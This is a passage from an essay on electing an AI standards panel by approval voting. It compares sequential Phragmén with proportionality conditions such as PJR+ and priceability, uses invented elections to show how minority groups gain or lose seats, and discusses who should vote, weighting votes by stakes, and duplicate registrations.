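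Brill and Peters study a stronger condition, PJR+, which avoids this. It requires the group's members to have only one losing candidate they all approve, rather than $\ell$ candidates in common. If such a group has at least $\ell n/k$ voters, the panel must include at least $\ell$ members who are each approved by someone in the group. In the Droop version, the group needs more than $\ell n/(k+1)$ voters. With the engineer on the panel and the nurse off it, the 34 voters could now claim a second member.

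The proof above also covers PJR+. It used the $\ell$ shared candidates only in step 1, to show that at least one of them lost. PJR+ assumes a shared candidate who lost, so the remaining steps still hold. EJR has a similar strengthening, EJR+, in which one voter in the group must approve $\ell$ panel members. Sequential Phragmén fails EJR+ because it fails EJR.

PJR+ made little practical difference compared with PJR in Brill and Peters's simulated elections. Its main advantage for a standards body may be that outsiders can check whether a committee satisfies it. Checking a committee against PJR is coNP-complete, whereas Brill and Peters give a method for checking PJR+ that stays fast in large elections.

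For a small panel, the check can be done in a spreadsheet. For each losing candidate and each set $T$ of panel members, including the empty set, it counts the candidate's supporters who approve no panel member outside $T$. The panel fails if any count reaches $|T| + 1$ Hare quotas. With five members, there are only 32 sets to try for each losing candidate. In the invented election, the panel chosen by the plain count fails for W1 and the empty set, because 25 of W1's supporters approve nobody on the panel and the quota is 20.

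### Equal budgets

Sequential Phragmén also satisfies a condition called priceability, which Peters and Skowron (2019) introduced in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*. A panel is priceable if equal budgets could explain it. The accounts work like those that Boehmer and colleagues propose for audits, except that every voter must have the same budget $b$. If $y_i$ is the total that voter $i$ has paid, then for every losing candidate $c$

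$$\sum_{i \in N_c} (b - y_i) \le 1.$$

Sequential Phragmén provides such a budget, with $b$ equal to the amount every voter has earned by the time the last member wins. The loads are the payments. A losing candidate's supporters cannot together have more than one unit left, because they would already have spent it on electing that candidate.

Brill and Peters show that a priceable panel with all its seats filled satisfies PJR+. Take a group with $\ell$ quotas of voters who all approve the same losing candidate. The budgets of all voters add up to more than $k$, so the group started with more than $\ell$ units. It has at most one unit left, so it has spent more than $\ell - 1$. No member costs more than one unit, which means that the group has helped to pay for at least $\ell$ members. (If the budgets add up to exactly $k$, everyone has spent everything and the same conclusion holds.)

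Peters and Skowron argue that equal budgets give voters equal power over the outcome, which is different from making them equally satisfied. In their example, six voters fill 12 seats. Voters 1 to 3 all approve the same three candidates, and each also approves one candidate of their own. Voters 4 to 6 each approve three candidates whom nobody else approves. Phragmén's rule elects all six candidates of the first three voters and two for each of the others. Each half of the voters decides half the seats, but voters 1 to 3 each approve four of the elected members, while the others each approve two. Thiele's rival rule elects three members whom each voter approves, but voters 1 to 3 then decide only three of the 12 seats.

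Equal power looks like the better aim for a panel that will vote on a standard. Three voters who share three members may be as satisfied as the other voters, but the other nine members can outvote those three.

### PJR+ as a minimum

There are many proportionality conditions, so an organiser could reasonably ask why they should insist on PJR+. Dong and Peters (2026) approach this question in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* by proposing four requirements for any sensible test of proportionality.

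- If every voter backs exactly one party's list, each party gets at least its share of the seats, rounded down, as long as it has enough candidates. With ten seats, 31% of the vote is worth at least three.
- A committee that passes the test still passes if a losing candidate withdraws.
- It still passes if some voters come to approve more of its members.
- It still passes if some voters cut their ballots down to members of the committee whom they already approved. These voters have everything they ask for, so they have no complaint.

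Dong and Peters prove that PJR+ meets these four requirements and that any other test meeting them is at least as strict. PJR and EJR both fail the third requirement. In one of their examples, four voters fill six seats, and voters 1 and 2 agree on two candidates, one of whom wins. Voter 1 also approves another winner. The committee satisfies both PJR and EJR. If voter 2 starts to approve that other winner too, the pair agree on three candidates and can claim three seats. They still have only two, so the committee now fails both tests, although the only change is that voter 2 approves one more of its members.

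The proof starts with a committee that fails PJR+ and simplifies the ballots until the failure is obvious. In an example with four voters and four seats, voters 1 and 2 both approve a losing candidate, d, and c1 is the only winner either of them approves. The proof removes the other losing candidates, has both voters approve c1, and has voters 3 and 4 approve exactly the other three winners. By the last three requirements, a proportional committee should remain proportional after these changes. But the voters now form two parties of two, and one party has only one of the four seats, which violates the first requirement.

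The result is persuasive because the four requirements are hard to object to, but it only establishes PJR+ as a minimum. A panel that satisfies PJR+ can still be badly unbalanced. Dong and Peters describe a six-seat committee on which two of the four voters have only one member between them, while the other two are heavily overrepresented. The committee satisfies even EJR+, because the first two voters approve no losing candidate in common. But it is not priceable, so sequential Phragmén would never elect it.

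### Average satisfaction

PJR either holds or fails, which says little about how many members a typical voter in the group will approve. Skowron (2018), in *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules*, measures this average. He proves that under sequential Phragmén, a group with $\ell$ Hare quotas of voters who agree on enough candidates will approve at least

$$\frac{\ell - 1}{2}$$

members each, on average. The rule cannot guarantee more than $\ell/2$, so the bound is almost exact. The best that any rule can guarantee is $\ell - 1$, which Proportional Approval Voting, the modern name for Thiele's rule, achieves.

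While a group $X$ has an unselected candidate whom all its voters approve, it never holds more than one unit in total, or $1/|X|$ per voter on average, because it would spend that unit on the candidate. The voters who pay for a particular member may hold more than this average, but Skowron shows that they pay less than $2/|X|$ each, averaged over the whole count. The group earns at least $\ell$ units and spends all but at most one of them. Dividing $\ell - 1$ by $2/|X|$ gives a minimum for the number of times that someone in the group pays for a member, and dividing again by $|X|$ gives the bound of $(\ell - 1)/2$ per voter.

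On a 12-seat panel, half the voters would have six quotas and be guaranteed an average of 2.5 members each. The four voters in the EJR example have two quotas, so they were guaranteed an average of 0.5, and they got 1. The developers and deployers in the invented election were also guaranteed only 0.5, and they got 3. These guarantees are worst cases, and cohesive groups probably do much better in most elections.

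By this measure, failing EJR may make little difference. Skowron notes that a rule known only to satisfy EJR has the same guarantee of $(\ell-1)/2$. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis, 2026) compares Phragmén's rule with the Method of Equal Shares, a newer rule that satisfies EJR, for votes on how to spend a public budget. The two rules have the same guaranteed average, up to small constants. On data from 100 real budget votes, they performed about equally well, though Phragmén's rule did slightly better when both rules also spent the leftover money.

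However, an average doesn't show how approvals are distributed within a group. In the election with 80 developers and 20 patient advocates, the advocates approve 1.25 panel members each on average, because five of them approve the whole panel and the other 15 approve nobody on it.

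## Which minority interests win a seat

Sequential Phragmén guarantees a minority a seat if the minority is large enough and its voters all approve at least one candidate in common. For a five-seat panel, large enough means more than one-sixth (about 16.7%) of the people who vote. The 20 patient advocates in the 100-ballot election met both conditions, and P1 won. A minority that fails either condition may still win a seat, depending on how everyone else votes.

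### A split minority

Suppose a second patient advocate, P2, also stands. Ten of the advocates approve only P1, the other ten approve only P2, and all other ballots stay the same.

| Seat | Next D candidate | Next W candidate | P1 or P2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.100 | D1 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.100 | D2 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.100 | W1 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.100 | D3 |
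| 5 | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.100 | D4 |

The developers and deployers now have four of the five seats with 55% of the ballots, while 20% of the voters approve nobody on the panel. The panel still satisfies PJR and PJR+ because P1 and P2 have only ten supporters each. By the end of the count, the 20 advocates have earned 1.45 units, which would be enough to elect a member if they could pool them. But each candidate's ten supporters have only 0.73 units, and nothing on the ballots shows that the two groups belong together.

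If just four of P2's supporters had also marked P1, P1 would have had 14 supporters and a score of 0.071, enough to take the last seat from D4. A ballot counts in full for every unelected candidate on it, so voters give up little by marking a second name. Splits should therefore be less common than in elections where each voter gets one mark.

The 20 patient advocates would still split their approvals between P1 and P2 if each half had never heard of the other half's candidate, or objected to them. Perhaps P1 wants hospitals to ask for consent before they use AI, and P2 wants them to adopt it faster where specialists are scarce. One could then argue that the 20 never had a single interest and that "patient advocates" is just the organisers' label. But each half would probably still prefer the other half's candidate to a fourth developer, and an approval ballot cannot record that preference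 unless voters approve both P1 and P2.

### A bridging candidate

Suppose the original ballots also included a candidate B, whom all 25 workers' representatives and all 20 patient advocates approve alongside their own candidates. B might be a nurse who works on patient safety. D1 wins the first seat at 0.018, followed by B at 0.022, D2 at 0.036 and D3 at 0.055. W1 wins the last seat at 0.062, and P1 loses at 0.072.

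P1 loses for the same reason as when the hospital safety officer stood. The advocates spent 0.44 of a unit on B, and when W1 wins they have only 0.80 of the unit that P1 costs. The workers' representatives spent as much per head, but there are more of them, so they can afford another member sooner. PJR does not help the advocates either, because it entitles a group of 20 to one member and they already have B.

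The two groups have two seats between them with or without B. What changes is that the workers' representatives now approve two members and the advocates approve one. (A sixth seat would have gone to P1, narrowly ahead of D4.)

Whether B represents the advocates depends on the question the panel is considering. Nurses and patients probably have similar views on how many missed sepsis cases are acceptable for an alert. They may disagree about whether a hospital should tell patients that a nurse overrode the alert, since staff could face discipline over it. If B sides with the staff, nobody on the panel speaks for the patients. But the advocates did mark B as acceptable, and a member with 45 supporters might influence the developers more than P1 would. Advocates who foresaw the problem could leave B off their ballots, though this is risky because the result depends on what the others do.

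In *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) worry about a similar outcome, in which groups are represented only by "benign candidates" whom everyone finds acceptable. They propose a condition called Distinctive Representation, which requires the committee to satisfy JR and each member to have exactly one Hare quota of supporters, rounded up. This is often impossible, so they also define a local version, which roughly requires that no single swap could bring a member's support closer to the quota while preserving JR.

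In the election with B, the local version would seat P1, but it would also seat B, W1, W2 and only one D candidate, leaving 55% of the voters with one seat in five. Chingoma and colleagues intend this result because they want to represent many different groups and do not think larger groups should get more members. The same result would be hard to defend for a panel that votes on standards.

Balanced JR is an existing condition that limits how many voters a single member can represent. Each voter is matched to one member, and with 100 voters and five seats each member gets 20. A panel fails if 20 voters all approve the same losing candidate and none of them approves the member they are matched to. The panel with B passes because B can be matched to the 20 advocates and W1 to 20 of the workers' representatives. Under Balanced JR, B cannot represent all 45 voters at once but can still count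 as the advocates' representative.

### An organised bloc and a scattered public

The split between P1 and P2 could happen on a much larger scale. In *Beyond Lower Quota*, Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026) simulated an election for ten seats with two groups of 50 voters. Voters and candidates were random points in two separate squares, with ten candidates in the first group's square and 90 in the second's. Each voter approved the ten nearest candidates, so everyone in the first group cast the same ballot, while the second group's approvals were scattered.

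The groups were the same size, so five seats each would be proportional. The table gives the second group's average over 1,000 simulated elections.

| Rule | Seats for the scattered group, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Method of Equal Shares | 1.7 to 3.4, depending on how it fills leftover seats |
| Sequential Phragmén | 3.4 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 3.5 |
| Sainte-Laguë approval voting | 4.9 |
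| Adams approval voting | 7.5 |

Under sequential Phragmén, the first group won 6.6 seats on average, spending one unit on each. The second group had just as many voters and so earned at least 6.6 units, but it spent only 3.4. The rest stayed divided among its voters because no remaining candidate's supporters together held a full unit. Candidates in the second group had between five and six supporters on average, while every candidate in the first had 50.

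Baychkov and colleagues describe this as overrepresentation of the first group. They do not call the second group underrepresented, because it consists of many subgroups that are each too small to have a claim under the usual conditions. That seems right as a matter of definition, although the scattered voters lose the same number of seats whatever the result is called.

The first group resembles an organised industry, and the second a diffuse public. A trade association can circulate an agreed slate, while patients and members of the public may each know a few local advocates. Baychkov and colleagues point out that a group with many candidates gets a similar advantage if all its voters coordinate on the same ten, so the industry would not need to have fewer candidates. The size of the effect in a real panel election is unknown. The simulation is an extreme case, and the gap would probably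 be smaller if the public's voters marked more names or had fewer candidates to choose from.

Sainte-Laguë approval voting almost closes the gap. It chooses the whole committee at once, by maximising

$$\sum_{i} \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2m_i - 1}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the number of committee members whom voter $i$ approves, and a voter with none adds nothing. Proportional Approval Voting works in the same way with $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$. A second member therefore adds a third as much as the first under Sainte-Laguë approval voting, instead of half as much, which favours candidates whose supporters have nobody yet.

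*Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) shows how approval rules become methods of dividing seats between parties when each voter backs one party's list. Brill and colleagues note that sequential Phragmén becomes the D'Hondt method, while var-Phragmén becomes the Sainte-Laguë method.

When the patient advocates are split between P1 and P2, Sainte-Laguë approval voting gives the fifth seat to P1 or P2 instead of D4, so half of the advocates have a panel member they approve. In the election with B, it elects the same panel as sequential Phragmén, and P1 still doesn't win a seat.

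Sainte-Laguë approval voting, like var-Phragmén, can shortchange large groups. If 67 of 100 voters approve one list and the other 33 form three groups of 11, each with its own candidate, Sainte-Laguë approval voting gives the large group three of six seats, although its proportional share is about four, and gives each small group one. Sequential Phragmén gives the large group all six. If the 33 had agreed on a single list, both rules would have given them two seats, so uniting would gain them two seats under sequential Phragmén and lose them one under Sainte-Laguë approval voting.

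Baychkov and colleagues prove that within a broad family of rules, Sainte-Laguë approval voting is essentially the only one that meets a condition called justified near quota. The condition requires, roughly, that no swap between a member and a losing candidate would bring both sets of supporters closer to their exact shares. Sequential Phragmén does not meet it. Sainte-Laguë approval voting, however, fails EJR+, which Proportional Approval Voting satisfies.

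Adams approval voting goes further. It first maximises the number of voters who approve at least one member, and only then takes into account how many approved members each voter has. In the split election it would seat both P1 and P2, giving 20 advocates as many seats as 55 developers and deployers. Baychkov and colleagues accept that it is fair to ask whether this overrepresents the scattered group.

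### How often groups agree

The guarantee matters less if few groups agree on enough candidates to qualify for it. Brill and Peters cite earlier experiments in which large cohesive groups were uncommon. One source, *How to Sample Approval Elections?* (2022), compared statistical models of approval ballots with 44 real votes on public budgets. According to Brill and Peters, its more realistic models tended to produce little cohesion.

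Their tests used only simulated ballots. They generated elections with 100 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats, and picked a committee at random in each one. For many settings, the random committee usually satisfied PJR. Dong and Peters write that voters in real elections also tend to share too few approvals for PJR to be a strict requirement.

*Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) explains part of this mathematically for JR. Suppose each voter approves each candidate independently with probability $p$. Once $s$ members are elected, the chance that a voter approves a particular loser and none of the $s$ members is $p(1-p)^s$. If that is below $1/k$ and there are many voters, it is very unlikely that any loser has a quota of unrepresented supporters. With ten seats, any four members are enough, whatever $p$ is. With five seats, any two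 are enough, because $p(1-p)^2$ never exceeds 0.148, and the other three seats could go to anyone without violating JR.

But purely random ballots contain no interest groups, and a panel election presumably would. In the original 100-ballot election, JR requires at least one member from each of the three groups.

Cohesion also seems to depend on the number of candidates. Chingoma and colleagues studied 152 sets of ballots derived from US Supreme Court opinions, each with only 8 to 11 candidates. When there were three or more seats to fill, almost every candidate had a full quota of supporters. A smaller proportion of candidates did in ballots from voting experiments held alongside French presidential elections, which also had few candidates, so a short candidate list does not ensure this level of support. A quota of supporters is enough for a claim to only one seat.

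PJR+ makes it easier for a group to claim more than one seat, since its members need to share approval of only one losing candidate. But it would not have helped the split advocates, because there was no candidate they all approved.

PJR+ also stops protecting a group once its shared candidate wins. In the election with B, a panel of D1, D2, D3, D4 and B would satisfy PJR+, even though 45 voters would have only one member between them. Those voters no longer have a losing candidate in common, and neither W1's 25 supporters nor P1's 20 are enough to claim a second member.

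Sequential Phragmén cannot elect that panel because the panel is not priceable. To buy four members, the 55 developers and deployers would each need a budget of at least 4/55, or about 0.073. With the same budget per voter, the other 45 voters would have 3.27 units in total. They would spend one on B and keep 2.27, but W1's supporters and P1's supporters can keep at most one unit per group, or two in total. Equal budgets therefore protect a minority with a popular bridging candidate better than PJR+ does.

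### Groups below the quota

A group smaller than the Hare quota (the number of voters divided by the number of seats) has no guarantee of representation, and stronger conditions do not necessarily change that. Becker and Frank describe an election with 12 voters and three seats in which eight voters approve of nobody on the committee. Three of the eight agree on a candidate, but they are one voter short of the quota of four. The committee still belongs to the core, a very demanding standard under which no group could use its own share of the seats to get a result that all its members prefer.

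Sequential Phragmén would not elect that committee. The three voters could elect their candidate with a load of 0.33 each, while the four voters who got all three seats would have to carry three units of load, an average of 0.75 each. Small groups often do better than their guarantee, as also happened in the split election, where P1 needed 14 supporters rather than 17. But they cannot know the threshold beforehand, because it depends on the other ballots.

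Much smaller groups need allies. If five of the 100 voters were patients with rare diseases, their candidate would have needed at least nine more supporters to win the last seat in that election. Those supporters might well come from the other patient advocates. The candidate would then have to appeal to people without a rare disease, and the allies would have less voting power left for a candidate of their own. The closest representation a group this small can win may be a general patient advocate who understands rare diseases.

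### Interests that cut across groups

Some interests have enough voters for a seat, but those voters are spread across the main groups. Disabled workers, for example, may object to how an AI system schedules shifts or measures performance, and they could be voting as hospital managers, union representatives or patient advocates.

Suppose a candidate X stands in the original election on this issue. Eight developers and deployers, seven workers' representatives and five patient advocates approve X as well as everyone they approved before. X has 20 supporters, the same number as P1, but the panel is still D1, D2, W1, P1 and D3. By the last round, X's supporters already carry load from the other winners, so X's score is 0.091. D3 takes the seat because its score is lower, at 0.055.

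This does not violate PJR, because each of the five members is approved by at least one of the 20. But all five may know nothing about disability.

If the 20 cared so much about the issue that they approved only X, X would win the third seat and the panel would be D1, D2, X, W1 and D3. P1 would lose, because only 15 patient advocates would still back P1. A voter who belongs to two minorities has the same budget to cover both as another voter has for one. This is fair in the sense that nobody counts twice, but it makes it harder for either minority to elect its own candidate.

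No rule can fully solve this problem. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* gives an example in which 12 voters fill three seats. Voters 1 to 4 approve one candidate, 4 to 7 a second, 7 to 10 a third, and 10, 11, 12 and 1 a fourth. Each group has a full quota of four voters, but only three of the four candidates can win. If the second candidate loses, voters 5 and 6 have nobody they approve. Voters 4 and 7 are still represented, so the group has no claim under JR.

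### Groups without an official category

A supporter of sequential Phragmén could reply that this is still better than having organisers decide which groups deserve seats. The rule uses no list of stakeholder categories, and any 17 of 100 voters who agree on a candidate are guaranteed a representative. Small rural hospitals, or the contractors who label training data, could therefore win a seat even if nobody had thought to reserve one for them. A fixed list would also have to place a disabled nurse in one category, whereas an approval ballot lets the nurse support candidates from several.

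This is a real advantage, but the election with X is a counterexample to the usual, stronger form of the reply, which is that a group able to agree on a candidate needs no official category. X's 20 supporters agreed on a candidate and were numerous enough to have a claim to a seat, but they ended up with members chosen for other reasons.

The reply also depends on the ability to agree being a good sign of a shared interest. The patient advocates were split, but they all spoke for people on whom AI systems would be used. They lost their seat because they had not coordinated, and a seat reserved for patients would have protected them. Trade associations and unions already have ways to settle on a slate, so relying on agreement alone will tend to favour them over people who have never met.

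Organisers could also combine the two approaches, as Elkind and colleagues did in simulations of gender balance. Fewer than half the seats were usually enough to satisfy JR, leaving the rest to balance the committee. PJR is stricter than JR and would probably leave fewer seats free, especially on a panel of five.

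## Whose ballots count

The number of seats sequential Phragmén guarantees a group depends on the group's share of the ballots, so the voter roll (the list of people who may vote) largely determines whom the panel represents. If the organisers of the invented election had registered 30 developers and deployers rather than 55, W2 would have won the fifth seat instead of D3. Both panels are proportional to their own ballots, so the PJR theorem is no reason to prefer one roll to the other.

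### The boundary problem

Political theorists call the question of who should belong to an electorate the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle it, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that handing the decision to a second democratic body only raises the same question about that body's members.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that each society could define its electorate however it liked. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's objection that Britain would then arguably have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. On Schumpeter's view, a trade association could limit a panel election to its members and call the result democratic. Song argues that equality, a value that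 underlies democracy, can guide the choice of who votes even though a procedure cannot.

The all-affected principle is a prominent proposal for deciding whose ballots count. In Dahl's version, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes later versions that also apply to companies, philanthropies and civic organisations, and so presumably to a private standards body.

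Robert Goodin took the principle much further in a 2007 article. As Song explains, Goodin thought it was circular to include only the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on the decision, which depends on who votes. Suppose a panel elected by hospitals and patients considers extending its standard to schools. If it decides not to, teachers' work doesn't change, so they seem to have had no claim to a vote. But if teachers had helped elect the panel, it might have extended the standard and changed how they work. Goodin's solution was to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question, which means virtually everyone in the world.

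Song replies that such a large electorate would lack the solidarity people need to deliberate together and keep their political influence roughly equal. She would limit the electorate to people within a state's territory.

Miller's reply, which matters more for a standards panel, is that having an interest in a decision usually entitles a person to due consideration, not to a vote. Job applicants, for example, should be judged on their merits, but they don't get to join the selection committee. A developer whose product a standard might keep off the market is in a somewhat similar position. The analogy is imperfect, because a standard sets general rules and does not choose between named applicants. But it weakens the argument that the industry needs votes because it has a lot to lose.

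Miller generally prefers the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people bound by a body's decisions. These people risk being dominated, and a vote gives them some protection. He doesn't think this principle is enough either. A residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings binds nobody, yet the residents should surely have a say.

### Patients, people abroad and future people

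Read literally, the all-subjected principle would produce a strange voter roll for an AI standards panel. It would include the developers and hospitals that a deployment standard binds, if it binds anyone, but exclude patients, who only feel the standard's effects. A patient whose sepsis goes undetected by an alert system never agreed to its use and may not know it exists.

Miller's reason for the principle fits some of these people better than the principle's wording does. He is concerned with power that shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. An AI system can be part of such power when an agency uses it to decide whether to investigate a family. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that people should share in governing an AI system insofar as it shapes their actions. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases a similar case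 on democratic legitimacy, and its examples include loans and university admissions.

People may also value being heard regardless of the result. Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment in which groups could discuss an algorithm's division of goods and change it. This control made participants see the process as fairer, even though 80% of groups left the division unchanged. A serious consultation might provide some of this benefit without giving anyone a vote.

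These arguments don't produce a short list of voters. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, describes every citizen as a stakeholder in AI, and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everyone is a stakeholder in public-facing systems. An organiser would do better to start from a particular standard. For a hospital standard, the patients with the clearest claim to a vote are those treated at the hospitals it covers.

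People abroad may have a claim too, for example if a vendor designs a tool to meet one country's standard and then sells it elsewhere. Suppose the organisers add 30 foreign voters who all approve a new candidate, F1. The panel becomes D1, F1, D2, W1 and P1, so D3 loses the last seat. The number of ballots that guarantees a seat also rises from 17 to 22, so the 20 patient advocates still elect P1 but are no longer guaranteed a seat. If the organisers added 500 foreign voters, none of the three original groups would be guaranteed a seat.

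Miller suggests that a body can also change where its decisions apply or which issues it covers, rather than who votes. A panel could restrict itself to domestic hospitals and leave cross-border questions to an international body. Goodin's later chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024) suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. A single panel election cannot limit votes this way, because the same members decide every question.

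Future people cannot vote, but Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent them. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey discuss this in more detail in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They would generally give the voting power of people who cannot represent themselves to whichever trustee is most likely to take proper account of their interests. That could cover small children and patients with severe dementia. For future generations, they would rely on the electorate as a whole, since most voters have or may have descendants and many care about the future regardless. Relying on the electorate is less reassuring when over half the voters represent companies and hospitals with budgets to meet.

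### Power in proportion to stakes

Everyone with an interest may deserve some say, but not necessarily an equal say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much their interests depend on which option is chosen. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define interests in terms of human flourishing, so having money at risk or feeling strongly is not enough. Their principle gives each person one vote when stakes are roughly equal, as they might be in a national election.

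Some argue that equal power can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because it lets people who are barely affected overrule those with the most to lose. They add that people have more control over their own lives when they have more power over the decisions that affect them most.

Their third argument is mathematical. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well person $i$'s interests fare under option $x$, and let $f$ be a concave function that gives priority to people who are worse off. In a vote between $x$ and $y$, person $i$'s ballot has weight

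$$w_i(x,y) = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for their own interests, the option whose supporters have the higher total of $f(I_i)$ has more weight behind it. The total weight for an option is the sum of what its supporters would gain, and the total against it is the sum of what its opponents would lose.

For example, suppose a testing requirement would lower $f(I_i)$ by one unit for each of the 55 developers and deployers, raise it by four for each of the 20 patient advocates, and leave it unchanged for the workers' representatives. The requirement loses by 55 to 20 if votes are equal, but wins by 80 to 55 if they are weighted by stakes.

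This result doesn't carry over directly to a panel election, because the theorem requires a separate weight for every pair of options. A panel election gives each voter one weight for all the questions the panel will later decide, but a developer may have a lot at stake in a disclosure rule and very little in whether patients hear about an alert. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, also study how weighting voters by their stakes can limit the harm from ballots that reveal too little about how much voters care. They too measure the quality of a single winner, so their bounds don't directly apply to a committee.

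Knowing more about AI would not give a voter's ballot more weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for experts because technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. An engineer can still influence the result by persuading other voters.

### Objections to weighting by stakes

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that the weight of a person's vote should reflect their stake in the decision, but reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of measuring stakes. On their reading, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give a heavier vote to somebody who is worse off than justice requires, even if the decision hardly affects that person. They also point out that people disagree about justice, so building one theory of it into the weights settles that disagreement before anyone votes. Voters given extra weight might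 also not use it to promote justice. For instance, patient advocates with heavier ballots could elect somebody who wants to drop testing requirements to speed up access.

Angell and Huseby prefer to weight each vote only by how much the decision affects the voter. This could give the heaviest ballots to wealthy people, or in this case large companies, because they have the most money at stake. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money is not necessarily a strong interest. A billionaire's investment could matter less than a poor community's loss of a site central to its way of life. They accept that some rich people would have more influence than some poor people.

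Another objection is that unequal votes damage relations between citizens. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* attributes this view to the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, but argues that people with different voting weights can still relate as equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just. The argument seems easier to accept for a specialised panel than for a parliament, since having less voting weight on hospital software implies little about a person's general standing.

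Measuring stakes is probably the most serious practical difficulty. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that an official body might struggle to collect data on everyone's stakes, and that the process could intrude on people's privacy. For a hospital standard, the body would have to decide whether a patient with a chronic illness has twice the stake of a healthy one, and what medical evidence a voter would have to provide.

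### Setting the weights

A ballot of weight two counts the same as two identical ballots of weight one, so the guarantee depends on a group's share of the total weight.

Doubling the weight of the 20 patient advocates would not change the panel in the invented election, because they already elect P1 and approve nobody else. If they all approved a second candidate, P2, that candidate would take the fifth seat instead of D3 once each advocate's ballot weighed more than about 1.83. A disagreement over whether patients have 1.8 or 1.9 times as much at stake as developers could therefore decide a seat, and it is hard to imagine evidence precise enough to settle it.

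Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should set the weights of stakeholder groups. This is better than leaving the choice to developers, but someone then has to choose the council, which raises the boundary problem again. The blockchain Polkadot avoids this problem by weighting votes by the currency that voters commit. That measure would be easy to check, but it would be plainly wrong for a panel meant to represent patients.

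### Organisations or individuals

The 100 voters in the invented election could be organisations, such as vendors, hospitals, unions and patient groups. Suppose instead that 1,000 individuals register, of whom 700 are patients, 180 are workers and 120 work for developers or deployers. If each group votes as a bloc and has enough candidates, the patients win four seats and the workers win one. The developers and deployers win none, although they would have won three with organisations as the voters.

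Both results come from the choice of roll, not from a failure of the rule. On the first roll, a hospital chain and a small patient group each have one ballot, however many people they speak for. On the second, the people who build and run the systems have too few ballots to secure a panel member.

Organisations are easier to identify and contact than individuals, their staff can read a long draft standard as part of their job, and they may have technical knowledge. But a single ballot may hide disagreement among an organisation's members. If 60% of a union's members prefer W1 and 40% prefer W2, the union might approve only W1, and the count would then omit the minority's preference. The union could instead split its ballot, giving 0.6 of its weight to W1 and 0.4 to W2.

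Weighting organisations by membership would bring the result closer to what a roll of individual voters would produce. It would also reward organisations that define membership broadly, perhaps by including everyone on a mailing list, and a nurse who belongs to a union, a professional college and a patient group would count three times.

An idea from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which Angell and Huseby discuss, could help with the last problem. Each person gets the same total voting power and divides it among the places where they have interests. In a panel election, the nurse could assign half a vote to the union and a quarter to each of the other two organisations. Angell and Huseby reject equal totals as an ideal because they think people with more at stake should have more power overall. But the idea still seems a sensible way to stop double counting between membership lists, provided the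 organisations are willing to share their lists with whoever runs the election.

### Duplicate and fake registrations

Duplicate registration lets voters set their own weights, because a second identical ballot has the same effect as doubling a voter's weight. If all 55 developers and deployers register twice, the ballot counts become 110, 25 and 20. D1 to D4 win the first four seats with scores from 0.009 to 0.036, and W1 wins the fifth with 0.040. P1's score would have been 0.050, so the patient advocates lose their only member.

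The panel satisfies PJR on the false roll of 155 ballots, so an audit that checks the count but not the roll would find nothing wrong. A group now needs 26 ballots to be sure of a seat, and the advocates have 20. Among the 100 real voters, however, the advocates make up a full Hare quota and approve nobody on the panel, so it fails even JR.

The industry would not need to double all its ballots, and the other groups could gain from cheating too.

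| Change to the roll | Ballots (D, W, P) | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55, 25, 20 | D1, D2, D3, W1, P1 |
| 26 extra industry ballots | 81, 25, 20 | D1, D2, D3, D4, W1 |
| 71 extra industry ballots | 126, 25, 20 | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5 |
| 12 extra workers' ballots | 55, 37, 20 | D1, D2, W1, W2, P1 |
| 7 patient ballots missing | 55, 25, 13 | D1, D2, D3, D4, W1 |

Duplicate registrations are hard to detect from the ballots. All 55 honest developers and deployers approve the same five candidates, so 26 more ballots approving those five would not stand out. Organisers have to find duplicates when people register.

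Checking individuals means confirming that each registration belongs to a different real person. Checking organisations also means looking at who owns them. A vendor with six subsidiaries could register all of them without using a false name, and a trade association could register alongside its own members. A limit of one ballot per corporate group would deal with the subsidiaries. Trade associations are harder to deal with because unions and patient groups also have federations, and a ban only on industry associations would be difficult to defend.

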